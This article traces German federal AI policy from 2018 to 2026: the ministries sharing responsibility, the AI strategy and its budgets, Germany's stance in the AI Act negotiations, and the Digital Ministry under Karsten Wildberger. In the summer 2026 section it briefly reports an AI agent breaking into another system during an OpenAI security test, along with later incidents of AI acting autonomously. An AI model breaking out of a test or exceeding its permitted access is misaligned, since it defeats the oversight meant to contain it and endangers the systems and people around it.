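# Germany's federal AI ministers since 2018 and its AI Act supervisor

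## Three ministries and the first AI strategy, 2018 to 2021

Germany has never had a federal minister for artificial intelligence (AI) alone. From 2018 the economics, research and labour ministries shared responsibility for it. A Digital and Transport Ministry claimed part of that responsibility from December 2021, and a new Digital Ministry under Karsten Wildberger has led on AI since May 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy, telecoms, post and railways, has been Germany's main supervisor under the AI Act since 29 July 2026. The Act is a European Union law that sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is.

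Much of this sharing follows from the rules of German government. Under Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the chancellor sets general policy guidelines, and within them each minister runs a ministry independently and on his or her own responsibility. The cabinet settles disputes between ministers. Most governments are coalitions, whose parties divide the ministries among themselves before they take office, so ministers who share a subject may well belong to rival parties. Each bill or EU negotiation has one lead ministry (*federführend*), occasionally two. The lead ministry drafts or negotiates for the whole government, but it has to get the agreement of the other ministries concerned.

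The table lists those mainly responsible for AI policy from March 2018 to December 2026. The CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, are conservative; the SPD is social democratic; and the FDP is liberal.

| Minister | Party | Ministry | In office | Part of AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Altmaier | CDU | Economic Affairs and Energy | 14 March 2018 to 8 December 2021 | AI in business; joint lead on the AI strategy |
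| Anja Karliczek | CDU | Education and Research | 14 March 2018 to 8 December 2021 | AI research; joint lead on the AI strategy |
| Hubertus Heil | SPD | Labour and Social Affairs | 14 March 2018 to 6 May 2025 | AI at work; joint lead on the AI strategy |
| Volker Wissing | FDP, no party from November 2024 | Digital and Transport | 8 December 2021 to 6 May 2025 | Digital policy |
| Robert Habeck | Greens | Economic Affairs and Climate Action | 8 December 2021 to 6 May 2025 | AI in business; joint lead on the AI Act |
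| Marco Buschmann | FDP | Justice | 8 December 2021 to 7 November 2024 | Joint lead on the AI Act |
| Bettina Stark-Watzinger | FDP | Education and Research | 8 December 2021 to 7 November 2024 | AI research |
| Cem Özdemir | Greens | Education and Research | 7 November 2024 to 6 May 2025 | AI research |
| Karsten Wildberger | CDU nominee | Digital Affairs and State Modernisation | from 6 May 2025 | Overall lead, including the AI Act |
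| Dorothee Bär | CSU | Research, Technology and Space | from 6 May 2025 | AI research |

### The strategy of November 2018

Altmaier, Karliczek and Heil took office together in Angela Merkel's last cabinet, a coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD. On 18 July 2018 that cabinet adopted key points for a national AI strategy. According to the announcement on de.digital (2018), a government website, several weeks of consultation with associations, employers, unions and experts would follow, and the strategy was due at the Digital Summit on 3 and 4 December. The cabinet adopted the strategy ahead of schedule, on 15 November, and the federal government sent it the same day to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments (Bundesregierung, 2018). In the covering letter, Altmaier named the research and labour ministers as joint presenters of the strategy.

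The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) has three goals of equal rank. The first is to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and so protect their competitiveness. The second is to ensure that AI is developed and used responsibly and for the common good. The third is to give AI an ethical, legal and cultural place in society through a broad public debate backed by policy. The ministries distinguished "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intellectual abilities, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems, and wrote the strategy only for weak AI. The risks it covers are therefore those of particular applications: discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, opaque decisions and lost jobs.

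Most of the measures are in the name of the government as a whole, but each of the three ministries had a recognisable role. Karliczek's research ministry was responsible for the science. The government wanted at least 100 additional AI professorships, a network of at least twelve research centres and application hubs, and a joint research network with France. It decided against a single national centre, arguing that German expertise was already spread across the country.

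Altmaier was responsible for getting the results into companies, above all small and medium-sized ones. Publicly funded "AI trainers" were to contact at least 1,000 firms a year, and start-ups were to get more support and venture capital. The economics ministry's largest visible project was an innovation competition, which opened on 25 January 2019 and drew more than 130 proposals. The ministry chose 16 platform projects for funding from 2020, in fields such as health, manufacturing, mobility and farming (Bundesregierung, 2019).

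Heil's labour ministry dealt with AI's effects on jobs. Its projects included an observatory to track how AI changes work and society, regional centres to advise firms and employees, and trials of AI inside companies, overseen jointly by employers and unions. Heil also had the most specific legislation of the three ministers to deliver. In the strategy, the government promised to confirm in law that works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside a firm, have a say when an employer introduces AI or uses it to select staff. It also promised to make it easier for works councils to call in an outside expert. Parliament passed these changes in the Works Council Modernisation Act, which has been in force since June 2021.

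### The money and the quarrel over who was in charge

The strategy's headline figure was about €3 billion in funding up to 2025, but little of it was settled in November 2018. The 2019 budget contained €500 million for that year and later ones. The rest was to come from later budgets and from a share of the planned growth in general research spending. The government expected states, companies and universities to at least double the total.

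A parliamentary answer of 1 February 2019 breaks down the €500 million (Bundesregierung 2019). Karliczek's ministry gave it on the government's behalf, in reply to questions from Green members of the Bundestag, including Dieter Janecek and Anna Christmann. Only €50 million was for 2019. The other €450 million was in commitment authorisations, which allow ministries to sign contracts that fall due in later years. All of it was blocked until the ministries agreed on a common plan, which they were still writing eleven weeks after the cabinet adopted the strategy.

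Meanwhile, the three ministries had smaller sums in their own 2019 budgets for AI measures already under way. The federal government listed €61.5 million for research, €29.9 million for economics and €0.84 million for labour. Although the three ministries shared the lead, the research ministry had two-thirds of this money and the labour ministry less than 1%.

Critics had attacked the arrangement from the start. In a motion of November 2018, the FDP, then in opposition, called France a better model because it had put one person in charge of AI (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018). France was promising €1.5 billion, half the German sum, so the FDP's complaint was more about direction than money. The Greens objected that the strategy lacked priorities, dates and indicators for measuring success, and that nobody could tell where the €3 billion would go. They asked whether coordination between ministries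 could keep pace with the technology, or whether Germany needed a new body like the one the United Kingdom had created.

The government replied that it needed no new structure. It said that AI cuts across many fields, so many departments had to contribute, and it called the coordination among them "appropriate to the task". Each activity had a lead ministry, whose duties included keeping in touch with related work elsewhere, and the Chancellery had a special coordinating role in digital policy. The government also rejected favouring particular fields, arguing that AI's effects on them were so uncertain that doing so would only narrow the options. When critics called €500 million a year too little compared with American and Chinese spending, it replied that the figure left out spending by the German states and private industry.

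This is partly persuasive, because a single minister would still have needed the labour ministry to change labour law and the research ministry to fund professors. But the answer leaves out who would decide when the departments disagreed. The €500 million, for example, was blocked because three ministries and their colleagues had not yet agreed.

In June 2020, as part of its pandemic stimulus package, the coalition raised planned federal spending on AI up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion. The cabinet adopted the updated AI strategy, which is often credited with the increase, only on 2 December. The update (Bundesregierung 2020) earmarked the new money chiefly for supercomputers, access to data, the existing research centres and regional clusters, but again did not include a plan for dividing the extra €2 billion. All these figures are budgets and plans, and do not show how much the ministries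 had paid out by the end of the legislative term.

After two years, the government's results were mixed. Six research centres were operating, and the labour ministry's observatory had opened, though its first indicators were not due until 2021. Only about 6% of German companies used AI, according to a study for the economics ministry that the government cited in the update, and those companies had failed to fill 43% of their AI vacancies in 2019. The government had not yet reached its goal of 100 professorships.

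The day before the cabinet met in 2018, Achim Berg, president of the industry association Bitkom, welcomed the government's wish to speed up but asked for more concrete measures (Bitkom, 2018). Two years later, his criticism of the update was close to the Greens'. He said that it lacked clear priorities and that its many projects had no targets to judge them by (Bitkom, 2020). Members of parliament made the same point late in 2020, in written questions to the government published by the Deutscher Bundestag, and asked for proof that the programmes and the money were having an effect.

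### Risk and regulation

In 2018 the three ministers took a cautious joint position on regulation. In the strategy's chapter on the legal framework, the German Federal Government called existing law a sound basis and promised to review it for gaps. Some respondents to the consultation had feared that stricter rules would drive away investment, while others had wanted rules against decisions that nobody could explain. The ministries leaned towards transparency but did not commit to a new law. They would examine whether public agencies or private auditors should check algorithmic decisions, and whether companies should have to disclose the whole decision process to such auditors, except for trade secrets. They also backed a French idea for an international body to monitor AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

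These are joint papers, and they show little of where Altmaier, Karliczek and Heil differed. Each minister's emphasis followed mainly from the department: Altmaier stressed adoption by firms, Karliczek open-ended research funding, and Heil employees' rights. Karliczek was confident in public. Presenting the update to the Bundestag on 16 April 2021, she told the opposition that it had no reason to be pessimistic, since Germany was a country of innovation and among the leading countries in basic research (Karliczek 2021, *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung, Anja Karliczek, zur Künstliche Intelligenz*).

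A more detailed scheme for regulation came from outside the three ministries. In July 2018 the government had appointed a Data Ethics Commission of sixteen independent experts, under the care of the interior and justice ministries. It reported on 23 October 2019 with 75 recommendations. The best known was to grade algorithmic systems by their potential for harm, which depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and to let the duties rise with the grade:

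1. Systems with no potential for harm, or a negligible one, need no special rules.
2. Systems with some potential for harm need measures such as transparency duties, a published risk assessment and checks after they come into use.
3. Where the potential is regular or significant, an authority may also have to approve the system beforehand.
4. Where it is serious, supervisors may need continuous access, for instance through a live technical interface.
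5. Where it is untenable, the law should ban the system wholly or in part.

The commission wanted the grading in an EU regulation rather than in German law alone. On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document setting out options for European legislation. The European Commission was considering new binding requirements only for "high-risk" applications, which would have left everything else to existing law.

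In its response later in 2020, the federal government supported European rules but rejected the two-way split. It asked for more than two levels, graded by the size and probability of the damage, and doubted that existing law would be enough for every system below the top level. It wanted no specific controls on applications that could do no harm. This matched the Data Ethics Commission's reasoning, but the government did not commit to the Commission's five levels.

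The government also saw a flaw in the proposed definition of high risk. Under the White Paper, a system would count as high-risk only if both its sector and its intended use were risky, with exceptions for cases such as recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). The government argued that the European Commission should reconsider the definition if it needed exceptions for such obvious cases.

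Germany's demands for high-risk systems were stricter than one would have expected from the 2018 strategy. The federal government wanted a register of these systems and mandatory reporting of accidents and incidents. It supported a compulsory conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the legal requirements, before the system enters the market and again after any substantial change. It also said that systems that keep learning in use must not do so uncontrolled, and that machines must not act in ways their makers did not intend. The government considered bans on certain applications worth examining, and noted that the debate over whether to allow remote biometric identification at all was still open.

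But the government asked for exemptions for research and for emergencies such as a pandemic, and for help for small firms with the costs. It wanted the police and security agencies, whose systems would nearly all count as high-risk, to deal with a central register of their own. It also resisted European intervention on liability for damage caused by AI. It accepted a targeted revision of the EU's product liability rules, so that software would clearly count as a product, but saw no need to harmonise national liability law, which it thought already protected victims well.

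In the response, the Bundesregierung also took an early position on who should supervise AI. It said that existing national authorities should do the checking, and that member states should build up or empower an authority only where none existed. It also said that each state should be able to name one institution to coordinate the rest, but did not say which German institution that would be.

Altmaier, Karliczek and Heil had little time left to act on these positions together. The federal government told the Bundesrat that the European Commission had announced its legislative proposal for 21 April 2021, five days after Karliczek's speech. Germany elected a new parliament that September, and the next government handled most of the negotiations on what became the AI Act. Heil stayed on as labour minister. Bettina Stark-Watzinger succeeded Karliczek on 8 December 2021 and took over a strategy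 she had not helped write.

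## Volker Wissing, Bettina Stark-Watzinger and the AI Act negotiations, 2021 to 2025

Olaf Scholz of the SPD became chancellor on 8 December 2021, leading a coalition with the Greens and the FDP. The FDP had wanted one person in charge of AI when it was in opposition, but the coalition divided responsibility for it among five ministers. Volker Wissing (FDP) ran the Digital and Transport Ministry, which was responsible for general digital policy. Stark-Watzinger (FDP) funded AI research. Robert Habeck (Greens) handled AI in business, Marco Buschmann (FDP) handled its legal side, and Heil still handled its effects on work.

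### Who led on the AI Act

Wissing, whom the press usually called the digital minister, did not lead on the AI Act. The economics and justice ministries negotiated it jointly under a decree that Scholz issued on taking office, as the government confirmed in *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2024). Wissing's ministry presented the government's agreed position in the Telecommunications Council, the meeting of EU ministers that handled the Act. His ministry also did not lead on the 2018 AI strategy, which the research, labour and economics ministries still ran together (Bundesregierung, 2024).

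Reinhard Brandl, a conservative member of the Bundestag's digital committee, told Wissing on 13 December 2023 that he liked the minister's views on the AI Act but did not have the impression that they had entered the negotiations, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023). Wissing replied that he and his ministry had played an important role. He said he had represented Germany in the G7 and G20 and had proposed that the G7 draw up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, partly to prepare the ground for the AI Act.

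That code was voluntary, and two other ministries still wrote Germany's position on the law. But Wissing had one means of pressure, which mattered in January 2024. Germany normally abstains from a vote in Brussels if its ministries cannot agree beforehand.

His ministry's AI project, Mission KI, was also voluntary. It was to connect data from different industries, design funding for AI innovations and develop test standards for an AI quality seal that companies could apply for. In December 2023 the ministry was still setting it up in Berlin and Kaiserslautern.

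### ChatGPT, the call for a pause and extreme risks

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. On 16 April Wissing called for regulation at European level. Tagesspiegel (2023) reported his call alongside a survey in which most respondents wanted stricter rules.

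By the end of the year he was putting more weight on the dangers of regulation. In December he told the digital committee that AI was "the great game changer" and needed rules, but that Europe should not become the most strictly regulated market. He preferred the G7 code mainly because he thought countries could control AI's security risks well only at the global level. He wanted laws to regulate uses of AI and, as far as possible, not the technology itself. He argued that AI was changing too fast for anyone to judge how far a law on the technology would reach, and that an unsuitable law might drive developers abroad.

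Stark-Watzinger set out her views most fully in her ministry's AI Action Plan of November 2023 (BMBF 2023). In the foreword she complained that extreme positions, which presented AI as a cure-all or as a risk to humanity, regularly got the most attention. She wrote that regulation or bans alone would not help, because Germany had to be able to build AI systems itself. Her ministry mentioned the demand for a moratorium as one of several reactions to ChatGPT, and argued that a country that mainly tried to slow AI down would lose both its benefits and any say in how it developed. The ministry wanted researchers to identify and assess specific risks case by case, and said policy should not follow "extreme or doomsday scenarios".

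This argument is about competition and does not address the central concern in the letter, that developers might build systems they could not control. A German decision to keep going would not have made such systems safer. The ministry did, however, concede that public acceptance of AI depended on limiting its harmful effects, and that regulation was part of the solution.

The ministry called the release of ChatGPT a milestone, because the public had knowingly tried out AI for the first time and because comparable German and European systems had often gone unnoticed. But it also thought that research had already produced much more powerful results, and that generative systems relied heavily on statistics rather than "genuine AI methods". Few researchers would make this distinction, since most modern AI is based on learning statistically from data.

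Stark-Watzinger's ministry argued that over-regulation could leave Germany behind "more carefree" countries. In its view, a law that made technical demands nobody could meet amounted to a ban, and too much bureaucracy could have a similar effect. Yet the ministry welcomed the AI Act's approach of grading duties by risk, and in 2023 Stark-Watzinger told Reuters that Europe's explainable and trustworthy AI was a competitive advantage (The Decoder's *Germany to invest more than €1.6 billion in AI in coming years*). She chiefly wanted the Act to exempt scientific research, and she sided with the European Parliament on this.

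### The dispute over foundation models

The European Commission drafted the AI Act before the release of ChatGPT, and its draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as selecting job applicants. This worked badly for foundation models, large models that companies can adapt to many tasks, because their developers often do not know what others will do with them. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models.

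The member states agreed their version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament adopted its own version on 14 June 2023, with binding duties for every developer of a foundation model. Before selling a model, the developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check the training data, and have the model tested, with independent experts involved. It would also have to register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used for training.

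The European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission then had to agree on one text in closed negotiations known as the trilogue. Spain negotiated for the member states because it held the rotating presidency of their Council. Germany therefore could not negotiate directly and had to influence Spain's mandate beforehand. The economics ministers of Germany, France and Italy met in Rome and agreed to draw up a joint position, and in November the three governments sent Spain a short paper.

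Germany, France and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer (*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). They meant that companies would sign up to a code and then be bound by its rules. Developers would have to publish a model card explaining how each model works (ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*). There would be no penalties at first, Euractiv (2023) reported.

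The three governments mainly argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology, because the risks lay in the applications (Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). They also did not want to write untested norms into law, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Codes are easier to revise than an EU regulation. The governments wanted the same rules for large and small developers, because customers might trust a small European company less if it did not have to follow them.

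On 28 November 2023, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that dropping foundation models from the AI Act would weaken the Act or cause it to fail. On 5 December, Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law, published an article criticising the plan as lofty principles with no outside check on whether companies kept them and no sanctions if they did not. The article attributed the plan to pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France.

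The critics had the stronger argument about small companies that build on someone else's model. A company that makes a recruitment tool this way is responsible for the tool, but only the model's developer knows how the model was trained and tested. Franziska Brantner, Habeck's parliamentary state secretary, told the digital committee much the same: small companies with high-risk products could be liable, and needed the relevant information from developers to make their products at all. The three governments had accepted part of this by asking for model cards, but a duty to disclose does little for the small company if the developer can ignore it without penalty. The governments were right, however, that nobody had yet established tests for foundation models, and the final Act leaves much of the detail to later codes and standards for that reason.

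### The compromise of December 2023

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. It sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. All of them have to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but the European Commission can also classify other models this way, for instance because they have many users. Open-source models are exempt from some of the duties, about which the German government had doubts.

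The deal kept codes of practice but changed their role. Developers can use them to show that they meet their legal duties until technical standards are ready, and the European Commission can fine developers who break the law.

German politicians disagreed about how much the paper had influenced the outcome. Brandl thought the negotiators had largely ignored it. Brantner answered that it had made a "very noticeable difference" compared with the starting positions of Parliament and Council. She pointed to the use of codes for models without systemic risk and said that Germany had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the regulation altogether. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the November paper, in which the three governments had opposed statutory rules for these models. They got flexibility over how developers comply, but lost on the main question of whether there would be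 binding duties at all.

Brantner's other successes were less disputed. The Act exempts research and development, as Stark-Watzinger had demanded, and provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision. It also bans social scoring and the use of AI to read employees' emotions at work.

Buschmann's ministry had a different priority from Wissing's. Its representative, Klaus Meyer-Cabri, told the committee that Germany had consistently wanted to ban real-time remote biometric identification in public completely, but allow its use on recordings. Most member states disagreed, including France, which was preparing for the Olympic Games. The resulting ban had exceptions for serious crimes, subject to a judge's approval, and Meyer-Cabri called it very close to the German position. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU thought the deal was the "worst of both worlds" because it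 permitted the infrastructure for surveillance and still burdened foundation models with bureaucracy.

### Germany's vote

In December, all the ministries said they would judge the deal once they had the full text. A member of the committee reminded the officials that, before the last round of talks, Wissing had said the failure of the AI Act would be less dramatic than getting it wrong. Brantner and Meyer-Cabri agreed that a good result came first, but both were fairly satisfied with what they had heard of the deal, while Wissing declined to give a verdict.

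In January Wissing was still withholding his support. A German abstention could have endangered the Act, because the Council needed the approval of states with 65% of the EU's population. At least four states can block a law if they represent more than 35%. Germany, France and Italy together have almost half, so they could have stopped the Act with one more country.

Even part of the industry did not want the Act to fail. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI industry association, criticised the Act's definition of AI but asked whether failure might do more damage than the law itself. European elections were due in June and a new European Commission would follow, so failure might leave companies facing months of uncertainty.

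Four days later Wissing dropped his opposition, and the government could agree on a joint position (Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024)). Bertuzzi reported for Euractiv in *EU* (2024) that Wissing was isolated among the coalition partners and that Berlin's decision had tipped the balance against France, which was still resisting. Wissing presented the outcome as an acceptable compromise. "I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). He promised to use all the leeway available in applying the Act to avoid double regulation.

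On 2 February 2024 the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Act. Habeck's ministry, the BMWK (2024), presented it as a way to promote innovation, build trust and protect fundamental rights. The SPD's two rapporteurs on the subject, Marvi and Zorn (2024), expressed relief in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*.

The government did not divide neatly along party lines. Habeck's ministry had helped write the November paper and, like Wissing, wanted light rules for foundation models, but it accepted binding ones to get a deal. Buschmann belonged to Wissing's party, but his ministry shared the lead in the negotiations and had already spoken well of the result. Only Wissing, who was not responsible for the negotiations, was prepared to risk their failure.

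### Stark-Watzinger's AI Action Plan

Stark-Watzinger published a summary of her Action Plan on 23 August 2023 and the full version on 7 November. It covered eleven fields, including computing power, skills, health and education. The ministry was already running 50 AI measures and promised at least 20 more. The plan's goals included overtaking Britain as Europe's leading country for AI publications and turning German research into products that people would notice.

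The headline sum was more than €1.6 billion for the legislative term. The ministry's own table shows how its AI budget developed (the figures for 2023 and 2024 are plans):

| Year | AI budget of the research ministry (million euros) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 17.4 |
| 2018 | 20.5 |
| 2019 | 41.9 |
| 2020 | 85.7 |
| 2021 | 120.2 |
| 2022 | 280.4 |
| 2023 | 427.2 |
| 2024 | 483.3 |

The last three years add up to about €1.2 billion, and the opposition asked where the rest of the €1.6 billion was. In the Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), the ministry explained that the €1.6 billion consisted of money it had already spent in that term, money it had committed to specific measures, and provisional items in the draft budget for 2024, including permission to sign contracts for later years. Of the 2024 budget, €232.8 million came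 from the previous government's stimulus package. Until 2022 the ministry had counted only its share of the extra money for the AI strategy, but it now included other projects clearly related to AI, so part of the increase in the table may be due to the change in counting.

The plan's summary also listed 150 additional professorships under "innovations", but the ministry admitted that they already existed and that it intended to use them better. So the government had by then passed its 2018 goal of 100.

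The industry's reactions were mixed. Bitkom (2023) welcomed the plan but could not see how it fitted into the government's overall strategy. It thought Germany's greatest weakness was getting research into companies, only 15% of which used AI. In November the KI Bundesverband complained in its *Pressemitteilung zur Veröffentlichung des Aktionsplans KI des Bundesministeriums für Bildung und Forschung* (2023) that, ten weeks after the summary, the ministry still had not broken down the €1.6 billion by measure.

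Stark-Watzinger had called the plan a first step towards renewing the whole government's AI strategy. The three lead ministries held five workshops on the strategy in July 2023 and commissioned a review from the OECD, but the coalition never adopted a new version. The coalition was also slow to spend the money it had inherited. Of the €5 billion announced for 2018 to 2025, the government had made €3.5 billion available as additional funds by March 2024. It had paid out €1.97 billion of this and committed another €1.04 billion.

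### The end of the coalition

On 6 November 2024, after months of argument over the 2025 budget, Scholz dismissed the finance minister and FDP leader, Christian Lindner, and the FDP withdrew from the government. Stark-Watzinger and Buschmann left office the next day, before parliament had passed a budget that could have funded the Action Plan in 2025. Cem Özdemir of the Greens, the agriculture minister, also took over education and research, six months before the next government took office.

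Heil stayed at the labour ministry. In October he and the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, had presented a draft law on employees' data, with rules for employers who use AI. Parliament did not pass it before the election of February 2025.

Wissing left the FDP but stayed in the cabinet as an independent. He kept the Digital and Transport Ministry and also took over Buschmann's justice ministry. This finally gave him a share of the lead on the AI Act, nine months after he had given up his resistance to it. By then the negotiations were over. The law to set up Germany's AI supervision was still unfinished when he left office on 6 May 2025.

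## The Digital Ministry under Karsten Wildberger, since May 2025

Friedrich Merz of the CDU became chancellor on 6 May 2025, leading a coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD. The same day he created the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, Germany's first separate federal ministry for digital policy, from parts of five ministries and the Chancellery. It took over general digital policy and telecommunications from Wissing's old department, which became a transport ministry again. It also took over the digitalisation of public administration from the interior ministry, and the lead on the AI Act, which the economics and justice ministries had shared.

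Other ministries kept several parts of AI policy. The interior ministry kept cybersecurity and the police, and the labour ministry, now under Bärbel Bas of the SPD, kept AI in the workplace. The largest part outside Wildberger's control is research, which is under Dorothee Bär of the CSU. Bär was state minister for digitalisation in Merkel's Chancellery from 2018 to 2021, with a coordinating role but no ministry. She now runs the Ministry of Research, Technology and Space, which succeeded the department Karliczek and Stark-Watzinger had led but is no longer responsible for schools.

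Bär's main programme is the High-Tech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted in July 2025. It lists AI as one of six key technologies and sets a goal for AI to generate a tenth of German economic output by 2030. The goal is more specific than anything in the 2018 strategy, but it is hard to check because statisticians have no agreed way to separate AI-dependent output from the rest. It also depends on companies adopting AI, which is more Wildberger's area than Bär's.

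Wildberger had never held political office before becoming minister. He has a doctorate in physics and worked as a management consultant, then for the telecoms companies T-Mobile, Vodafone and Telstra and on the board of the energy company E.ON. From 2021 he ran Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. He therefore knew AI mainly from companies that buy and use technology, and as minister he has talked most about how quickly firms and public offices can adopt it.

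### Lighter rules, 2025 to spring 2026

In 2025 Wildberger argued for fewer duties and later deadlines under the AI Act. The duties for high-risk AI systems, which cover sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards for meeting them were not ready. On 18 November, at a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin, Germany and France jointly asked for a twelve-month delay. The missing standards were a good reason to wait but a weaker reason to loosen the duties, since companies can hardly judge how burdensome a duty is before they know what it involves.

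Wildberger presented the bill for the KI-MIG, the law that names Germany's AI Act supervisors, to the Bundestag on 20 March 2026. His speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* (2026), began with the example of a founder from Munich whose AI made production up to 20% more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework in the US was faster and implementation simpler. He warned that if Germany regulated away every risk in advance, others would set the standards and Germans would have no chance to build their own values into the technology.

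The story is weak evidence against the AI Act. The duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and software that makes a factory more efficient would often fall outside them. Wildberger also said that well-made EU rules could be an advantage for Germany, and that trustworthiness would decide who succeeded in health care, public administration and industry. He called safety a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors, and denied that it was a brake.

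The dangers he described in March were social. He said AI would change the labour market, and that growth would bring prosperity only if the productivity gains reached people. He warned that children who left their thinking to chatbots might lose creativity, resilience and moral judgement. He also said that AI reasons, plans and acts, so the values its makers build into it determine whose interests it serves. He did not discuss what would happen if an AI system acted against its makers' intentions.

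Wildberger wanted his own ministry to lead by example. It was already using Kipitz, an AI tool for public administration, and had set up an "Agentic AI Hub" to bring in start-ups that build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own. Menhard (2026), in *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*, objected that this did not address the real problem, which is that German authorities store what they know in documents rather than as machine-readable data. Menhard considered agents that work opaquely and make too many errors a poor substitute for fixing that. The objection is strongest for decisions about individual people, where an authority has to give reasons, and weaker for tasks such as finding the right form, where an agent's errors do less harm.

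In June the ministry confirmed that Wildberger himself used AI, after reports that AI had written speeches and guest articles for him (Kurier's *Deutscher Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Reden und Gastbeiträge von KI schreiben* (2026)). His speeches are still a record of government policy, since he is responsible for them however they were drafted, but they are less useful as a guide to how he expresses himself.

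### The incidents of summer 2026

His emphasis changed in July, after an AI agent broke into another system during a security test by OpenAI. On 30 July he told Reuters that the incident showed the need for stronger safeguards and greater European self-sufficiency in AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026).

These answers address two different problems. Building AI in Europe does not by itself make it easier to control, because a European agent could break out of a test just as an American one did. Self-sufficiency does help against dependence, of which Germany had a recent example in June, when the US government blocked access to Anthropic models that were good at finding software vulnerabilities. Asked about the decision, the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt (CSU), warned that countries unable to help shape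 the technology could quickly be "among the victims" (dpa's *Minister* (2026)).

In early September Wildberger went further and called for an international AI authority modelled on nuclear oversight. "The risks are real," he said in response to the latest incidents with AI agents, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026), a report on FinanzNachrichten.de.

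The obvious model for an AI authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison is only partly helpful, because inspectors can count and seal uranium, whereas anyone who has a copy of an AI model can make another. Large data centres are easier to find and monitor, so an AI authority would probably have to start there. The agency also depends on treaties that states have accepted, and it leaves the licensing of reactors to national governments. An AI authority would need the consent of the United States and China above all, because most of the leading developers are there.

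Later in September, 22 heads of state and government similarly called for stricter international oversight of the most capable systems, a proposal critics dismissed as a sham solution (Reich, 2026, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

The head of Anthropic had called for better control and slower development across the AI industry, and other AI company leaders agreed. The researchers who commented for the Science Media Center, a German press service, supported regulation and evaluation of models and considered the risks real but hard to measure (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026, *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*). In mid-September the Digital Ministry said a pause was not an option for Europe and announced that Germany would raise the issue of AI oversight in the G7.

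A pause in Europe alone would achieve little, since it would not bind the companies with the strongest models. Stark-Watzinger's ministry had made much the same argument in 2023. But the company leaders were talking about the whole industry, and the ministry did not say in its answer whether Germany would support a slowdown that also bound American and Chinese developers. The G7 could prepare such an agreement but could not conclude it without China, which is not a member.

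At the United Nations on 26 September, the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul (CDU), criticised AI companies' voluntary commitments and called for better testing of models before release and an obligation to report security flaws, according to ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026). Three years earlier, Germany had asked the EU to rely on codes of conduct for foundation models. President Trump had just rejected stricter regulation, which was a more immediate obstacle to Wadephul's proposals.

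A few days later, Wildberger directly demanded more safety from the companies developing AI. He warned of the technology's risks, citing a growing number of incidents in which AI had acted autonomously (*Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026)).

### Growth again, autumn 2026

In October Wildberger proposed taxing revenue from AI, but by November he was again talking mostly about growth. He wanted Germany to be an "AI country" by 2030 and promised both speed and trust, according to Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026). At the government's digital summit in Berlin that week, he invited the audience to join "Team Yes", which saw AI as an opportunity, and assigned the doubters to "Team No". He called for large-scale deregulation and a clear strategy for securing computing power.

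Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, accused Wildberger of ignoring the social questions. The organisers had either not invited civil-society groups or moved them to side events. Kai Dittmann of the Society for Civil Rights, which takes fundamental-rights cases to court, felt there was no discussion of whether people could reach public offices online and whether those offices protected their privacy. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, thought simply demanding more AI would only increase justified scepticism.

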